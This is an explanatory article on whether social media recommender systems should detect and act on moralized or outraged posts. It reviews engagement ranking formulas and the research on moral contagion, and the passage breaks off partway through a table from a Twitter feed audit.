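# Should recommender systems detect and act on moralized content?

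## What moralized content is and how a feed ranks it

A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders the posts each user of a social media platform sees. On the largest platforms, it mainly estimates how likely a user is to like, answer, share or linger on each available post, and puts the posts with the highest estimates near the top. Some posts are moralized, meaning that they present their subject as a matter of right and wrong, and the angry ones among them often do well under this kind of ranking. Platforms can now train software to recognise moralized posts, and can then move those posts up or down. The people who run a feed have to decide whether it should do either, and regulators, researchers and users have to judge that decision.

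Supporters of intervention point out that the existing ranking already reflects a choice. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) argues that ranking by engagement is "far from value-neutral" because it favours content that excites, surprises or provokes. On this view, a platform that ignores the moral character of posts still has a policy towards them, but has not examined it. Opponents worry about who would make these judgements. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also record complaints that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently, and that moderators mistake posts for hate speech when members of minority groups call out racism by repeating insults they have received.

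Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues note in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* that outrage motivates people to punish wrongdoing, promotes cooperation and helps start movements for social change. Critics blame it for polarization, disinformation and the chilling of public speech, though at the time of the paper there was little evidence that social media worsens these problems by amplifying outrage. A ranking rule that reduces partisan hatred could therefore also demote a true report of abuse.

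### Labels for moral speech

Moralized content presents its subject as a matter of right and wrong rather than of taste, fact or interest. "A city that can pay for a stadium has a duty to keep its night shelter open" is moralized, while "The night shelter closes on Friday" is not. Researchers draw the boundary in different places. *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* (Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, 2020) counts content as moralized if it refers to something people typically think of in terms of the good of a unit larger than the individual, such as a society. This includes a message about gun control but not one about cute kittens. Labellers using this test don't have to decide what is actually right, which is a real advantage across cultures. But the test depends largely on topic, so a ranker that used it would probably count the bare news of the shelter's closing as moralized, along with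 a large share of all news and politics.

Moral-emotional words carry both moral meaning and emotion, such as "hate" in "I hate that we are closing the shelter in January". In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) compared the words of 563,312 tweets with a moral dictionary and an emotion dictionary, and counted a word as moral-emotional if it appeared in both. Each such word was associated with about 20% more retweets (an incidence rate ratio, the multiplier on the expected count, of 1.20), a pattern they called moral contagion. Word lists inevitably miss some relevant words, such as "diabolical" in a tweet from their data that called gay marriage "a diabolical, evil lie aimed at destroying our nation". Matching words to lists also leaves out context, so "hate" counts the same in "I hate Mondays" as in the complaint about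 the shelter.

Moral outrage is anger or disgust at a perceived moral wrong, usually with blame and a wish to see someone held to account. For example, a post about the closure of a homeless shelter might read, "Six councillors voted to put people on the street in January. Remember their names in May." The anger is implied, so a tool that counts words could easily miss it. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues gave the people who labelled their tweets a three-part definition of outrage: the writer has feelings about a perceived violation of their own morals; the feelings are emotions such as anger, disgust and contempt; and the writer also reacts by, for example, blaming someone, holding them responsible or wanting to punish them. Someone who only grieves for the shelter does not meet this definition. On 26,000 tweets, the team's outrage labels correlated only weakly with those of a general classifier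 for negative sentiment (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in rank), so a tool that finds unhappy posts is a poor substitute for one that finds outrage.

Outrage is also narrower than moral emotion in general, which includes guilt, shame and the uplift people feel when they witness goodness. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026), a study of news on YouTube in Korea and the US, classes outrage as an "other-condemning" emotion, meaning one directed at someone else. These labels describe what a post expresses. Brady and colleagues could not measure whether the author felt anything while writing it, and did not claim to.

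Much of the vocabulary for describing moral language comes from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory which holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns, usually listed as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Experimenters use these categories to classify wrongs. *Social threat indirectly increases moral condemnation via thwarting fundamental social needs*, for example, found that social exclusion had its most pronounced effect on judgements of harm. The dictionary used in the 2017 retweet study, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, is also based on this theory. The categories determine which moral content a feed's detector can find. A detector that recognised only harm and fairness would flag a post about a cruel landlord but miss one about a desecrated grave, although both are moral complaints.

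### Toxicity, incivility and partisan animosity

Toxicity is about how something is said and how it affects readers. The best-known measure is Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The sentence about the city's duty is moralized but not toxic, while "Your lasagne is garbage and so are you" is toxic but has little or no moral content.

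Perspective API's definition of toxicity has two problems. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from feeds reduced the time people spent there, so toxicity does not simply drive readers away. They also found that Jigsaw's instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone or for its expected effect alone, while the public definition requires both. Researchers who relied on the scores will need another instrument anyway, because the service stays active only until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

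Incivility usually means breaching the norms of respectful public argument, for example by name-calling in a debate. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on congressional tweets in which Perspective's toxicity scores matched human labels for political incivility poorly, with an F1 of at most 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were flagged correctly with the share of uncivil posts that were flagged, and a perfect tool scores 1. Using a toxicity score to find moral outrage would take the tool even further from its intended purpose.

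Partisan animosity is expressed hostility toward supporters of the other party, so whether a post qualifies depends on its target. Contempt for everyone who voted for an official qualifies, but fury at a named official over a documented act does not, even if the official belongs to a party. The term can also refer to an attitude. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) uses it for hostility and aversion to the opposing party, which a survey can measure but a post may not reveal.

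*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) treats partisan animosity as one of eight components of a broader category, antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA). The other seven are support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust, social distance, and biased evaluation of politicized facts. A political post counts as AAPA if it expresses at least four of the eight, so many outraged posts would not qualify.

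Piccardi and colleagues hoped to change affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. The standard instrument is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party, and describe affective polarization as hostility toward opposing parties. The two measures usually move together, but not always. If that person's ratings both rise by two degrees, to 82 and 22, hostility has fallen but the gap is still 60.

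### How engagement-based ranking orders posts

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will do something with them. For each candidate post, a model estimates the probability of each possible action, and the system combines the estimates into a single number:

**score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)**

The weights reflect how much the platform values each action. A model trained on past behaviour estimates the probabilities, so the same post can score high for one user and low for another.

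Twitter published such a formula, with its weights, in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had done so before, and that the system behind the formula was standard. The company, now called X, still uses a formula of the same form. In the notes to its May 2026 code release, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions, including liking, replying, reposting and following the author, as well as blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative weights. The list also includes dwelling on a post. Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of dwell time from the 2023 formula because, he argued, optimizing for it amplifies content people cannot help staring at.

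Facebook's feed has the same basic structure. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a lightweight model first narrows the posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages to about 500. Other models then predict how the user will respond to them, and the system sorts the posts by a relevance score.

As a hypothetical example of how the formula treats moral content, suppose a like has weight 1, a reply has weight 10, and nothing else counts. The feed has four posts to rank for one user.

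| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: denounces documented police abuse | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 |
| B: calls the other party's voters evil | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85 |
| C: reports news of a flood | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32 |
| D: shares a recipe | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |

The feed shows the posts in the order B, A, C, D, with the post this user is least likely to like first and the one they are most likely to like last. The formula has no term for morality. The moral content of A and B raises their rank through the reply column, because people argue with posts like these and the formula counts a furious reply as much as a grateful one.

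This ranking depends mostly on the reply weight. If a reply counts the same as a like, the scores become 0.16, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.21, which puts the recipe first and the attack on voters last. B overtakes A only when a reply is worth more than 2.5 likes. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that documentation released alongside the 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, well above the 10 used here, and 150 times if the post's author engaged with the reply. Nobody outside the company can repeat this calculation with current numbers, because the code X released in 2025 sets all 30 ranking weights to zero by default and the system loads the real values from elsewhere.

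Negative weights offer some protection, though they are not a moral judgement. If post B had a 1% chance of being reported, and a report had a weight of −20, B's score would drop to 0.65, just below A's. But users report posts for many reasons, and someone who dislikes criticism of the police might report A.

A and B are both moralized by the definitions above, and both may well express outrage, but only B is hostile to the other party's supporters. A label for moral outrage would therefore apply to both posts, while a label for partisan animosity would apply only to B, so the choice of label determines much of what a ranker could do.

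### Detecting is not acting

Detecting moralized content means labeling it, whether to measure how much there is or to audit what the ranker does with it. A system acts on the content when it lets the label change a post's rank. The same classifier can be used for both, and a person can reasonably support one and oppose the other.

In the example, two of the four candidates are moralized, and they take the top two places. An auditor who labels the candidates and the finished feed can see that the ranking has concentrated moral content at the top, and can report this without moving any posts. The auditor can't tell from this alone whether the concentration is bad. Acting on it requires the further judgement that some of these posts deserve less reach, or more. Mistakes also do more harm once the label affects rank, because misreading a post then takes an audience away from its author, whereas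 in an audit it only shifts a percentage slightly.

A platform can also change where moral content ranks without a detector. In the example, lowering the reply weight did this without anyone classifying posts. Facebook's "Show less" button, which temporarily lowers the score of a post and others like it, leaves the judgement to the user. Someone who distrusts any corporate classifier of moral speech can still support either approach.

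X's code includes an example of detection without action. Bekavac and Mayer found that Grok, the company's language model, can attach thirteen annotations to each post in the ranking pipeline, including one for its political inclination, with values such as left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is used only for metrics. The audit confirmed that no filter, score adjustment or model input in the released code uses it.

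Even so, the label carries risks. When a logging switch is on, the system records how many left, right and neutral posts each viewer received, under that viewer's user ID. Bekavac and Mayer warn that inferring the politics of identifiable people in this way comes close to processing data that European privacy law specially protects. The release doesn't define "left" or "right". Outsiders also can't tell from it whether the logged counts are used for advertising or profiling, or whether some unreleased part of the system uses the label for something else.

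## Does moral-emotional language make posts spread further?

Posts with more moral-emotional words get more reposts on average, by about 12 or 13% for each additional moral-emotional word in the largest pooled estimate. The association varies widely in strength by topic, and on a few topics it reverses. Nearly all of the evidence comes from observing existing posts, so it doesn't establish whether the words themselves caused people to share. Much of the argument goes back to a single study of Twitter.

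### The 2017 study of retweets

The 2017 study by Brady and colleagues examined tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, three issues that sharply divided Americans. The team used a moral dictionary and an emotion dictionary to make three lists: 329 words found only in the moral dictionary, such as "duty", 819 found only in the emotion dictionary, such as "fear", and 159 moral-emotional words found in both. As a check, the team showed 50 people unlabelled sets of words from the lists and asked which set best combined morality and emotion, and 76% picked the moral-emotional set.

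For each tweet, the researchers counted the words from each list and the number of retweets. Retweet counts don't suit ordinary regression, because most tweets get none and a few get a great many. Only 30% of the gun control tweets had any. The team therefore used negative binomial regression, a method for counts whose variance is much larger than their mean. In simplified form, the model is an equation for the logarithm of the expected count:

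**ln(expected retweets) = a + b₁ × moral words + b₂ × emotional words + b₃ × moral-emotional words + controls**

The controls included how many followers the account had, whether Twitter had verified it, and whether the tweet had a link, photo or video. Because the equation predicts a logarithm, each extra word multiplies the expected count instead of adding to it. The multiplier for one moral-emotional word, called the incidence rate ratio (IRR), is e raised to the power b₃. For instance, a b₃ of 0.18 gives an IRR of 1.20.

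| Topic | Tweets | IRR, moral words only | IRR, emotional words only | IRR, moral-emotional words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 102,328 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Same-sex marriage | 47,373 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Climate change | 413,611 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.24 |

Purely moral words had almost no association with retweets, and purely emotional words were associated with retweets on only two of the three topics. Only words in both the moral and emotional dictionaries were associated with clearly more retweets on all three. Brady and colleagues therefore treated moral contagion as separate from the general tendency of emotional messages to spread.

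An IRR multiplies the number of reposts a post can expect, so its practical effect depends on how large that number already is. Suppose a post can expect two reposts and the IRR is 1.12. One moral-emotional word raises the expectation to 2.24. Three such words multiply it by 1.12 three times, which gives 2.81. At the original estimate of 1.20, three words would give 3.46. With an IRR of 1.12, one word takes a post that can expect half a repost to 0.56, which nobody would notice, but takes a post that can expect 1,000 to 1,120. If the association is causal, it therefore matters mostly for posts that would have done well anyway.

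### Which emotions, and among whom

The 2017 result is often taken to mean that anger spreads, but whether positive or negative words went with more retweets depended on the topic. When Brady and colleagues split the moral-emotional words into positive and negative ones, each positive word in a tweet about same-sex marriage went with 92% more retweets, and each negative word with 13% fewer. Most people tweeting about the subject at the time were in favour, and many were celebrating with the hashtag #lovewins. On climate change, each negative word went with 31% more retweets, and positive words had no clear association. On gun control, each negative word went with 19% more retweets, while the estimate for positive words (9% more) narrowly missed statistical significance.

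The team also looked at particular emotions. Anger was associated with more retweets on climate change and fewer on same-sex marriage, and disgust showed no significant association. Sadness was the only emotion with a consistent pattern, which was fewer retweets on all three topics. So the study gives limited support for designing a feed to act on moral outrage specifically. Moral emotion spread when it fitted the mood of the people discussing the topic, and on one of the three topics that mood was joy.

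The researchers estimated each user's political leaning from the accounts they followed, then counted retweets from the poster's own side and the other side separately. On gun control, they estimated that moral-emotional language spread 20% more strongly within the poster's own side, although this result only just reached statistical significance. On climate change the difference was 34%, and it was larger among conservatives than among liberals. On same-sex marriage the estimate was 10%, but it was too uncertain to rule out a difference of zero or a negative one.

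The method divides liberals from conservatives at a single point on a scale, so two moderates with almost identical views can land on opposite sides. The results barely changed when Brady and colleagues left out the middle 10% or 20% of authors. They suggest that this kind of spread may help explain why political discussion online often happens in echo chambers. Retweets are a partial guide to who sees a post, because someone on the other side might read it, dislike it and reply without retweeting it.

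### Six new collections of tweets

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, tested whether the finding held for other subjects. They first reran the original analysis on the 313,002 distinct tweets in the cleaned data that Brady and colleagues (2017) had published, and got the same three IRRs. Without the controls, however, the IRR rose from 1.19 to 1.36 for gun control and fell from 1.24 to 1.15 for climate change. For same-sex marriage it fell to 1.08, which is not statistically distinguishable from no association. Brady and colleagues had reported that omitting the controls made almost no difference.

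Burton and colleagues then applied the same word lists to six more collections of tweets. They had gathered two themselves, one on COVID-19 and one on the Mueller report (the special counsel's account of Russian interference in the 2016 US election), and took the other four from public archives. They also counted the letters X, Y and Z in every tweet, for reasons explained below.

| Subject | Tweets | IRR per moral-emotional word (95% interval) | IRR per letter X, Y or Z |
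|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15 (1.11 to 1.18) | 1.08 |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91 (0.88 to 0.95) | 1.13 |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28 (1.16 to 1.42) | 1.12 |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 (0.98 to 1.06) | 1.01 |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89 (0.72 to 1.13) | 1.00 |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 (0.77 to 1.38) | 0.89 |

Moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets in only two of the six. The team had the information to add the original study's controls for only those two. With the controls, the Mueller figure stayed at 1.27, but the COVID-19 figure dropped to 1.01 and was no longer significant.

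Only two of the six collections support moral contagion, but of the other four, only #MeToo is a real counterexample. The Women's March and Brexit collections are small, and their intervals are wide enough to include an IRR of 1.12, so they can't count as evidence against an effect of that size. The election collection contains only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it can't show why some tweets spread and others don't, which is most of what the hypothesis is about. The #MeToo collection has 151,035 tweets and an interval entirely below 1, so moral-emotional words were associated with fewer retweets on that subject.

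The word lists may be part of the problem. Burton and colleagues compared the dictionary method with human judgements of moral expression in two other sets of tweets. A model built on the dictionaries scored 83% at distinguishing moral from non-moral #MeToo tweets, where guessing would score 50%. On a set of hate speech messages, it scored 52%. If accuracy varies this much between topics, the method could miss a real association between moral-emotional language and sharing, or produce a false one.

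### What the letters X, Y and Z show

Burton and colleagues counted the letters X, Y and Z in posts because nobody has a theory that these letters make people share. The standard analysis still found "XYZ contagion" in four of the six collections, so a positive result from that analysis is weak evidence for any theory of why posts spread.

The team also compared how well the two counts predicted retweets, using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra variable. The letter count did better than the count of moral-emotional words alone in five of the six collections, though the margin was small for the election tweets, and in the Women's March tweets a higher letter count predicted fewer retweets. Compared with the 2017 study's fuller model, which included all three word lists, the letter count did better only for #MeToo and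 the Mueller report. According to the paper's abstract, the moral contagion model performs no better than the letter model. That is harsher than these results, since the fuller model did better in the other four collections.

The letters most likely predict retweets because they correlate with something else. Longer tweets, for example, contain more of every letter and may also give readers more to react to. Burton and colleagues suggest that rare letters might attract attention, but only to show how easy it is to make up an explanation after seeing the result. Their concern applies to any feature of a text. In a large, messy collection of tweets, many features will correlate with retweets because they also correlate with topic, length, author or timing, and such correlations can reappear in new data. Burton and colleagues cite a similar problem in epidemiology, where the usual regression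 methods made acne, headaches and height look contagious.

These results don't rule out an effect of moral-emotional words. A nonsense variable can predict retweets well even when a meaningful variable also matters. The comparison used separate models, so it doesn't show whether moral-emotional words would still be associated with retweets after controlling for the letters. Burton and colleagues also couldn't run the letter test on the original tweets, because the data lacked the retweet counts their method needed. They accept that moral contagion may well exist, and note that laboratory work seems to support it.

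### Specification curves

Reasonable researchers analyzing retweets can disagree about which controls to include and what to do with extreme cases. In a laboratory test of reaction times, a response that takes ten times the average probably means the participant wasn't paying attention, so the researcher can drop it. But a tweet with 100,000 retweets is not an error, and may be exactly what a study of virality should explain.

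A specification curve shows how much such choices matter. The researcher runs every defensible version of the analysis and plots the estimates from lowest to highest. The finding holds in every version if the whole curve lies above zero, but depends on the version chosen if the curve crosses zero. Burton and colleagues did this for their three largest collections, first with the moral-emotional words as the predictor and then with the letters. They varied the controls and removed either no tweets or the 10, 100 or 1,000 that had spread furthest. This gave 80 possible models each for COVID-19 and the Mueller report, and 56 for #MeToo, where some of the information was missing.

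The median estimates for moral-emotional words correspond to IRRs of about 1.20 for COVID-19, 1.11 for the Mueller report and 0.98 for #MeToo. Depending on the collection and the model, an analyst could have reported a positive association, a negative one or none. The median for the letters, a meaningless predictor, was positive in all three collections, so by this measure the letters were more consistent than moral-emotional words. The sizes of the two associations can't be compared directly, because one is per word and the other per letter.

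For the COVID-19 tweets, the median model gives the same 20% that the 2017 study reported, while the model with that study's own controls gives 1%. Believers and skeptics of moral contagion could therefore each cite a defensible estimate from the same data. A specification curve doesn't settle which of them is right because it counts every model equally, even though some are better than others. For instance, an analysis that ignores how many followers an author has is hard to defend.

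### The replication and the pooled estimate

*Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (Hendrix, April 2021) reported that the 2017 team had repeated its study on five newer controversies: Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings, the budget standoff over Donald Trump's border wall, the ban on transgender people in the US military, the death of George Floyd, and masks during the pandemic. The team published the work in a journal four years later, as *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). The replication covered 849,266 messages, and the team had registered its analysis plan in advance. Each moral-emotional word was associated with about 15% more shares (an IRR of 1.15). The team found the association again when it used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, instead of dictionaries to identify moral-emotional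 language, so the result is less likely to depend on one particular word list.

They also pooled all the data they could find, covering 4,821,006 messages from 27 studies by five laboratories. Sources give two slightly different averages, though the difference has no practical importance. The paper's record at Northwestern University, where Brady works, gives 1.12, with a 95% interval of 1.06 to 1.19. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a catalogue of repeated studies, quotes 1.13 (1.06 to 1.20) from the paper's abstract in its entry on the 2017 study by Brady and colleagues. Hendrix reported the lower figure in 2021, so 1.13 is probably the final one.

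The IRR means that the expected number of shares rises by 12% for each moral-emotional word. Summaries often say, as the abstract does, that a message is 12% more likely to be shared for each such word. This isn't quite the same, because the expected number can rise when a few popular posts become more popular, even if the chance that an ordinary post gets shared at all stays the same.

The pooled estimate is evidence against one criticism, that the original finding was a fluke of three topics. If it had been, the average over 27 studies should have been close to 1, but it was 1.12 or 1.13. That is lower than the first study's 1.20 and the replication's 1.15, but estimates of an effect often shrink after the first study.

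Some caution is warranted because Brady and Van Bavel, two of the four authors, also wrote the original study and had a stake in how the test came out. Registering the plan in advance and including other laboratories' data limit how much that stake could have affected the result. Burton and colleagues had argued, however, that registration isn't enough, because it commits researchers to one analysis without showing whether a different, equally sensible one would have produced a different result.

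The interval of 1.06 to 1.19 describes the uncertainty about the average across studies. It does not predict the result for a new topic, and individual topics clearly fall outside it. The intervals for #MeToo (0.88 to 0.95) and the Mueller report (1.16 to 1.42) are so far apart that chance is a poor explanation for the gap. More studies will make the average more precise, but they won't bring those two topics closer together. The spread between topics is more useful than the average to a platform deciding what to do about posts on a new controversy.

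### Language models as the measure

In the Oxford research note *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the three original collections and Burton and colleagues' six, using a small language model instead of a dictionary to identify the moral content of tweets. In tests against human labels, language models were somewhat better than dictionaries at telling whether a tweet was moral at all. With the new measure, moral content was associated with significantly more retweets in seven of the nine collections, and several of the IRRs were very large: 3.73 for gun control, 3.35 for COVID-19 and 2.79 for climate change. For #MeToo, the association changed from negative with the dictionary (0.91) to positive with the language model (1.92). There was no significant association for same-sex marriage or the Women's March.

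These figures don't show that moral contagion is several times stronger than previously thought, because the reported variable is moral foundations, meaning moral content of any kind, with separate controls for emotional and moral-emotional language. The closest measure in the 2017 study is purely moral words, which had almost no association with retweets. The unit is probably different too, though Cheng and colleagues don't state their scale. A dictionary IRR is for one extra word, whereas a model that labels a whole tweet as moral or not would compare moral tweets with all the others.

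Their comparison column also mixes results for different kinds of words. The dictionary figures match the 2017 results for purely moral words on the three original topics, and Burton and colleagues' results for moral-emotional words on five of the other six. The note's description of effects as about three or six times larger than before therefore compares different things.

The note is work in progress, with further studies planned on how long moral content keeps spreading and whether it causes the spread. It still offers a reason to doubt one part of the original theory. If a better measure finds that moral content goes with more retweets even without emotional words, the results for words like "duty" may have been weak because a list of 329 words is a poor way to identify moral posts. That matters for a feed because a label for moral content would cover far more posts than a label for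 moral emotion. The case for paying attention to such posts would then rest partly on their moral subject, whatever their tone.

### Blame and topic on Weibo

The most detailed evidence on why topics differ comes from China. In *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, Li, Wang and Cao (2025) analysed 189,872 posts about 105 events on Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter. They sorted the events into three groups by whom or what the public was likely to blame. The first group involved misconduct by particular frontline officials, such as a police officer who kicked a student. The second involved disputes about how the education system is run, where people usually blame a rule or an institution. The third involved gender-based violence, where people tend to blame both the individual and the wider society.

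For the cases about officials, each additional moral-emotional word per 100 characters was associated with 34% more reposts (an incidence rate ratio of 1.337). The same increase was associated with 4% more reposts for education (1.037) and 16% fewer for gender-based violence (0.844). Li and colleagues conclude that moral-emotional language spreads most when readers have a particular person to blame. This fits older research suggesting that people respond with anger when they hold an individual responsible, and with sympathy when they see the cause as structural.

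The small positive result for education is doubtful because a few very active accounts seem to have produced it. Among people who posted only once on education, the IRR was about 0.97. About 27% of authors in the whole dataset had posted more than once, and one author in the education group had posted 380 times. Account type also mattered in the cases about officials, where unverified users got many more reposts when they used moral-emotional language, but verified accounts, which include media and institutions, did not get noticeably more.

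Blame is a plausible explanation for these differences, but Li and colleagues assigned it by topic and did not ask readers whom they held responsible. The three groups also differ in other ways, and the one on gender-based violence contains only 17 events. Censorship could also play a part. Li and colleagues point out that Weibo is more likely to restrict posts that criticise the system than posts that criticise one official, which could lower the figures for education regardless of what readers wanted to share.

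The result for gender-based violence resembles Burton and colleagues' result for #MeToo, which came from a different platform and language. In both cases, people discussing abuse got fewer reposts when they used more moral-emotional words. The parallel is suggestive at best, since the language-model analysis in the Oxford note gave the opposite result for #MeToo. Still, if a platform demoted moral-emotional posts on the grounds that they have an unfair advantage, it would also demote posts about sexual violence that may have had no advantage.

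Li and colleagues couldn't test moral anger because words expressing it were too rare in their data. In posts about gender-based violence, moral-emotional words that expressed fear were associated with 31% more reposts, although moral-emotional words as a whole were associated with fewer.

### Condemnation in news videos

The best recent evidence on outrage itself comes from YouTube. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* covers 397,897 videos that 7 Korean and 16 American news channels posted in 2024. The researchers trained a model to use each video's title and thumbnail to estimate the probability that the video condemned someone else's morality. They then related this probability to views, likes and comments, controlling for channel, video length and date.

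Videos that expressed condemnation had more views, likes and comments in both the US and Korea. In the US, videos to which the model gave a 100% probability of condemnation had nearly twice the views, more than twice the likes and three times the comments of videos to which it gave 0%. In Korea, they had 4% more views, 16% more likes and 73% more comments. Videos that expressed praise had fewer views and comments in both countries, and videos that showed people suffering had fewer likes and comments.

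Those numbers compare the two ends of the scale, and most real videos differ by less. If the model's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the US result implies about 25% more comments and the Korean one about 12%. The study did not measure shares, so it doesn't directly show whether posts spread further. It did measure signals that an engagement-based ranker can use, and the association is strongest for commenting, which takes the most effort of the three.

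The controls include the channel, so angrier outlets having bigger audiences can't explain the result. Topic is a more serious problem, because people might well comment more on a criminal trial than on a death, even if the titles were equally restrained. The most condemning US videos were about subjects like Donald Trump's hush money trial, and the most praising ones marked the death of Jimmy Carter.

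### Do the words cause the sharing?

In all of these studies, it is hard to separate the effect of moral-emotional language from other causes of sharing. A shocking event makes people write in moral terms and share more, so the two can rise together without either causing the other. Committed partisans probably use more of this language and have followers who are keener to repost, and controlling for the number of followers doesn't account for that keenness. The platform's ranking may also have shown some posts to more people.

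Popularity can also make people angrier. PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study* describes eight studies, including experiments that varied the number of likes and retweets participants saw on a tweet. Viral posts made people feel more threatened and more likely to respond angrily. A tweet's own popularity can't explain its wording, because the tweet was written before anyone shared it. But once a subject has gone viral, people may write about it more angrily, and their posts may then spread because the subject is already popular.

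Experiments can separate these possibilities by controlling what people read. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) conclude from a series of experiments that moral-emotional expression has a causal role in partisans' willingness to share political messages. People who identified strongly with their party, or held more extreme views, were more likely to share such messages, even after the researchers accounted for how strongly participants felt about the issue. Briefly reminding participants of their party identity had mixed results.

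The experiments also suggest that people may share moral-emotional messages to improve their standing among allies. Participants thought that people who shared these messages were more committed to their own party, but also less open-minded and less worthwhile for the other side to talk to. This motive would fit the 2017 study, which found stronger spread within political groups on two of its topics.

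These experiments are the best evidence that moral-emotional wording causes sharing, but participants only reported what they would share. On a real platform, people scroll quickly through posts an algorithm has selected, and the reactions of people they know can affect what they do. The experiments make it credible that wording matters to some degree, but they do not confirm that each moral-emotional word increases sharing by 12% on a live feed. A direct test would publish versions of the same post that differ only in their moral-emotional words, show them to randomly chosen users and count the reposts.

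Even real reposts may not result in further action. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) reports on an analysis of more than a million posts that linked to Change.org petitions. Outrage drew attention to the petitions online but didn't always lead to signatures.

Whether a platform needs to know if moral-emotional language causes posts to spread depends on what it wants to do. An association is enough to predict which posts will spread, or to audit which ones are spreading, provided someone checks it for each topic. But telling authors that calmer wording will reduce their reach assumes that the wording causes the spread. So does arguing that moral-emotional posts get their audience from their language and that a ranker should remove this advantage. If a post about a police killing spreads because of the killing, a rule that demotes it for its language takes away an audience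 that the news attracted.

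## What the ranking adds to what people choose to share

An audit of Twitter in 2023 found that engagement-based ranking showed people more angry and hostile political posts than they would have seen from the accounts they follow alone. It also found that users didn't much want the political posts the ranking chose for them. The audit measured anger and partisan hostility, which overlap with moral outrage but aren't the same. Researchers know less about what happens when users see which posts do well and write more like them.

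### Why repost counts mix preference with exposure

A post's repost count depends on how many people saw it and what share of them reposted it. Suppose 1,000 people see a calm post about the closing of a night shelter and 2% repost it, while 4,000 people see an angry one and 1% repost it. The angry post gets 40 reposts and the calm one 20, although readers were twice as likely to share the calm one. Anyone who sees only the counts will conclude that people prefer to share anger. The 2017 study of retweets controlled for each author's number of followers, but a ranker can show a tweet to many more or many fewer people than follow its author.

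A post's position also matters once it is in the feed. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts and asked them to pick one to three posts to read more about. Different people saw the same ten posts in randomized order. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds that someone picked it by about 40%, so a post with a 30% chance at the top would have about a 20% chance further down. Because the order was random, position must have caused the difference. Yet participants rarely gave position as a reason for their choice, and they didn't rate the lower posts as less relevant, trustworthy or well made. Picking a post from a screenshot does take less commitment than reposting it.

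An emotional post may do well because its readers chose to follow an emotional account, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They draw a comparison with YouTube, whose recommendations were believed to lead viewers to extreme channels. Later studies found that viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions or links from other sites.

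An audit can collect two feeds for the same user at the same time: the one the platform ranked by engagement, and a chronological one with the latest posts from the accounts the user follows. If the ranked feed is angrier, the user's choice of accounts can't be the whole explanation. But the ranker could still be showing people what they would have picked themselves. Someone who follows a newspaper, for example, may want only its most infuriating stories, and has no easy way to request them. To check this, the audit also has to ask users which of the posts they want to see.

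### Twitter's ranked feed and the chronological one

Milli and colleagues made all these comparisons in February 2023, with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, hiding them from view in the meantime. The team also retrieved the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then rated these tweets, about twenty each, in random order and without labels showing which feed they came from. For each tweet, they judged what the author felt, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also rated the slant, any hostility towards a political out-group, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

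The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| Rating | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
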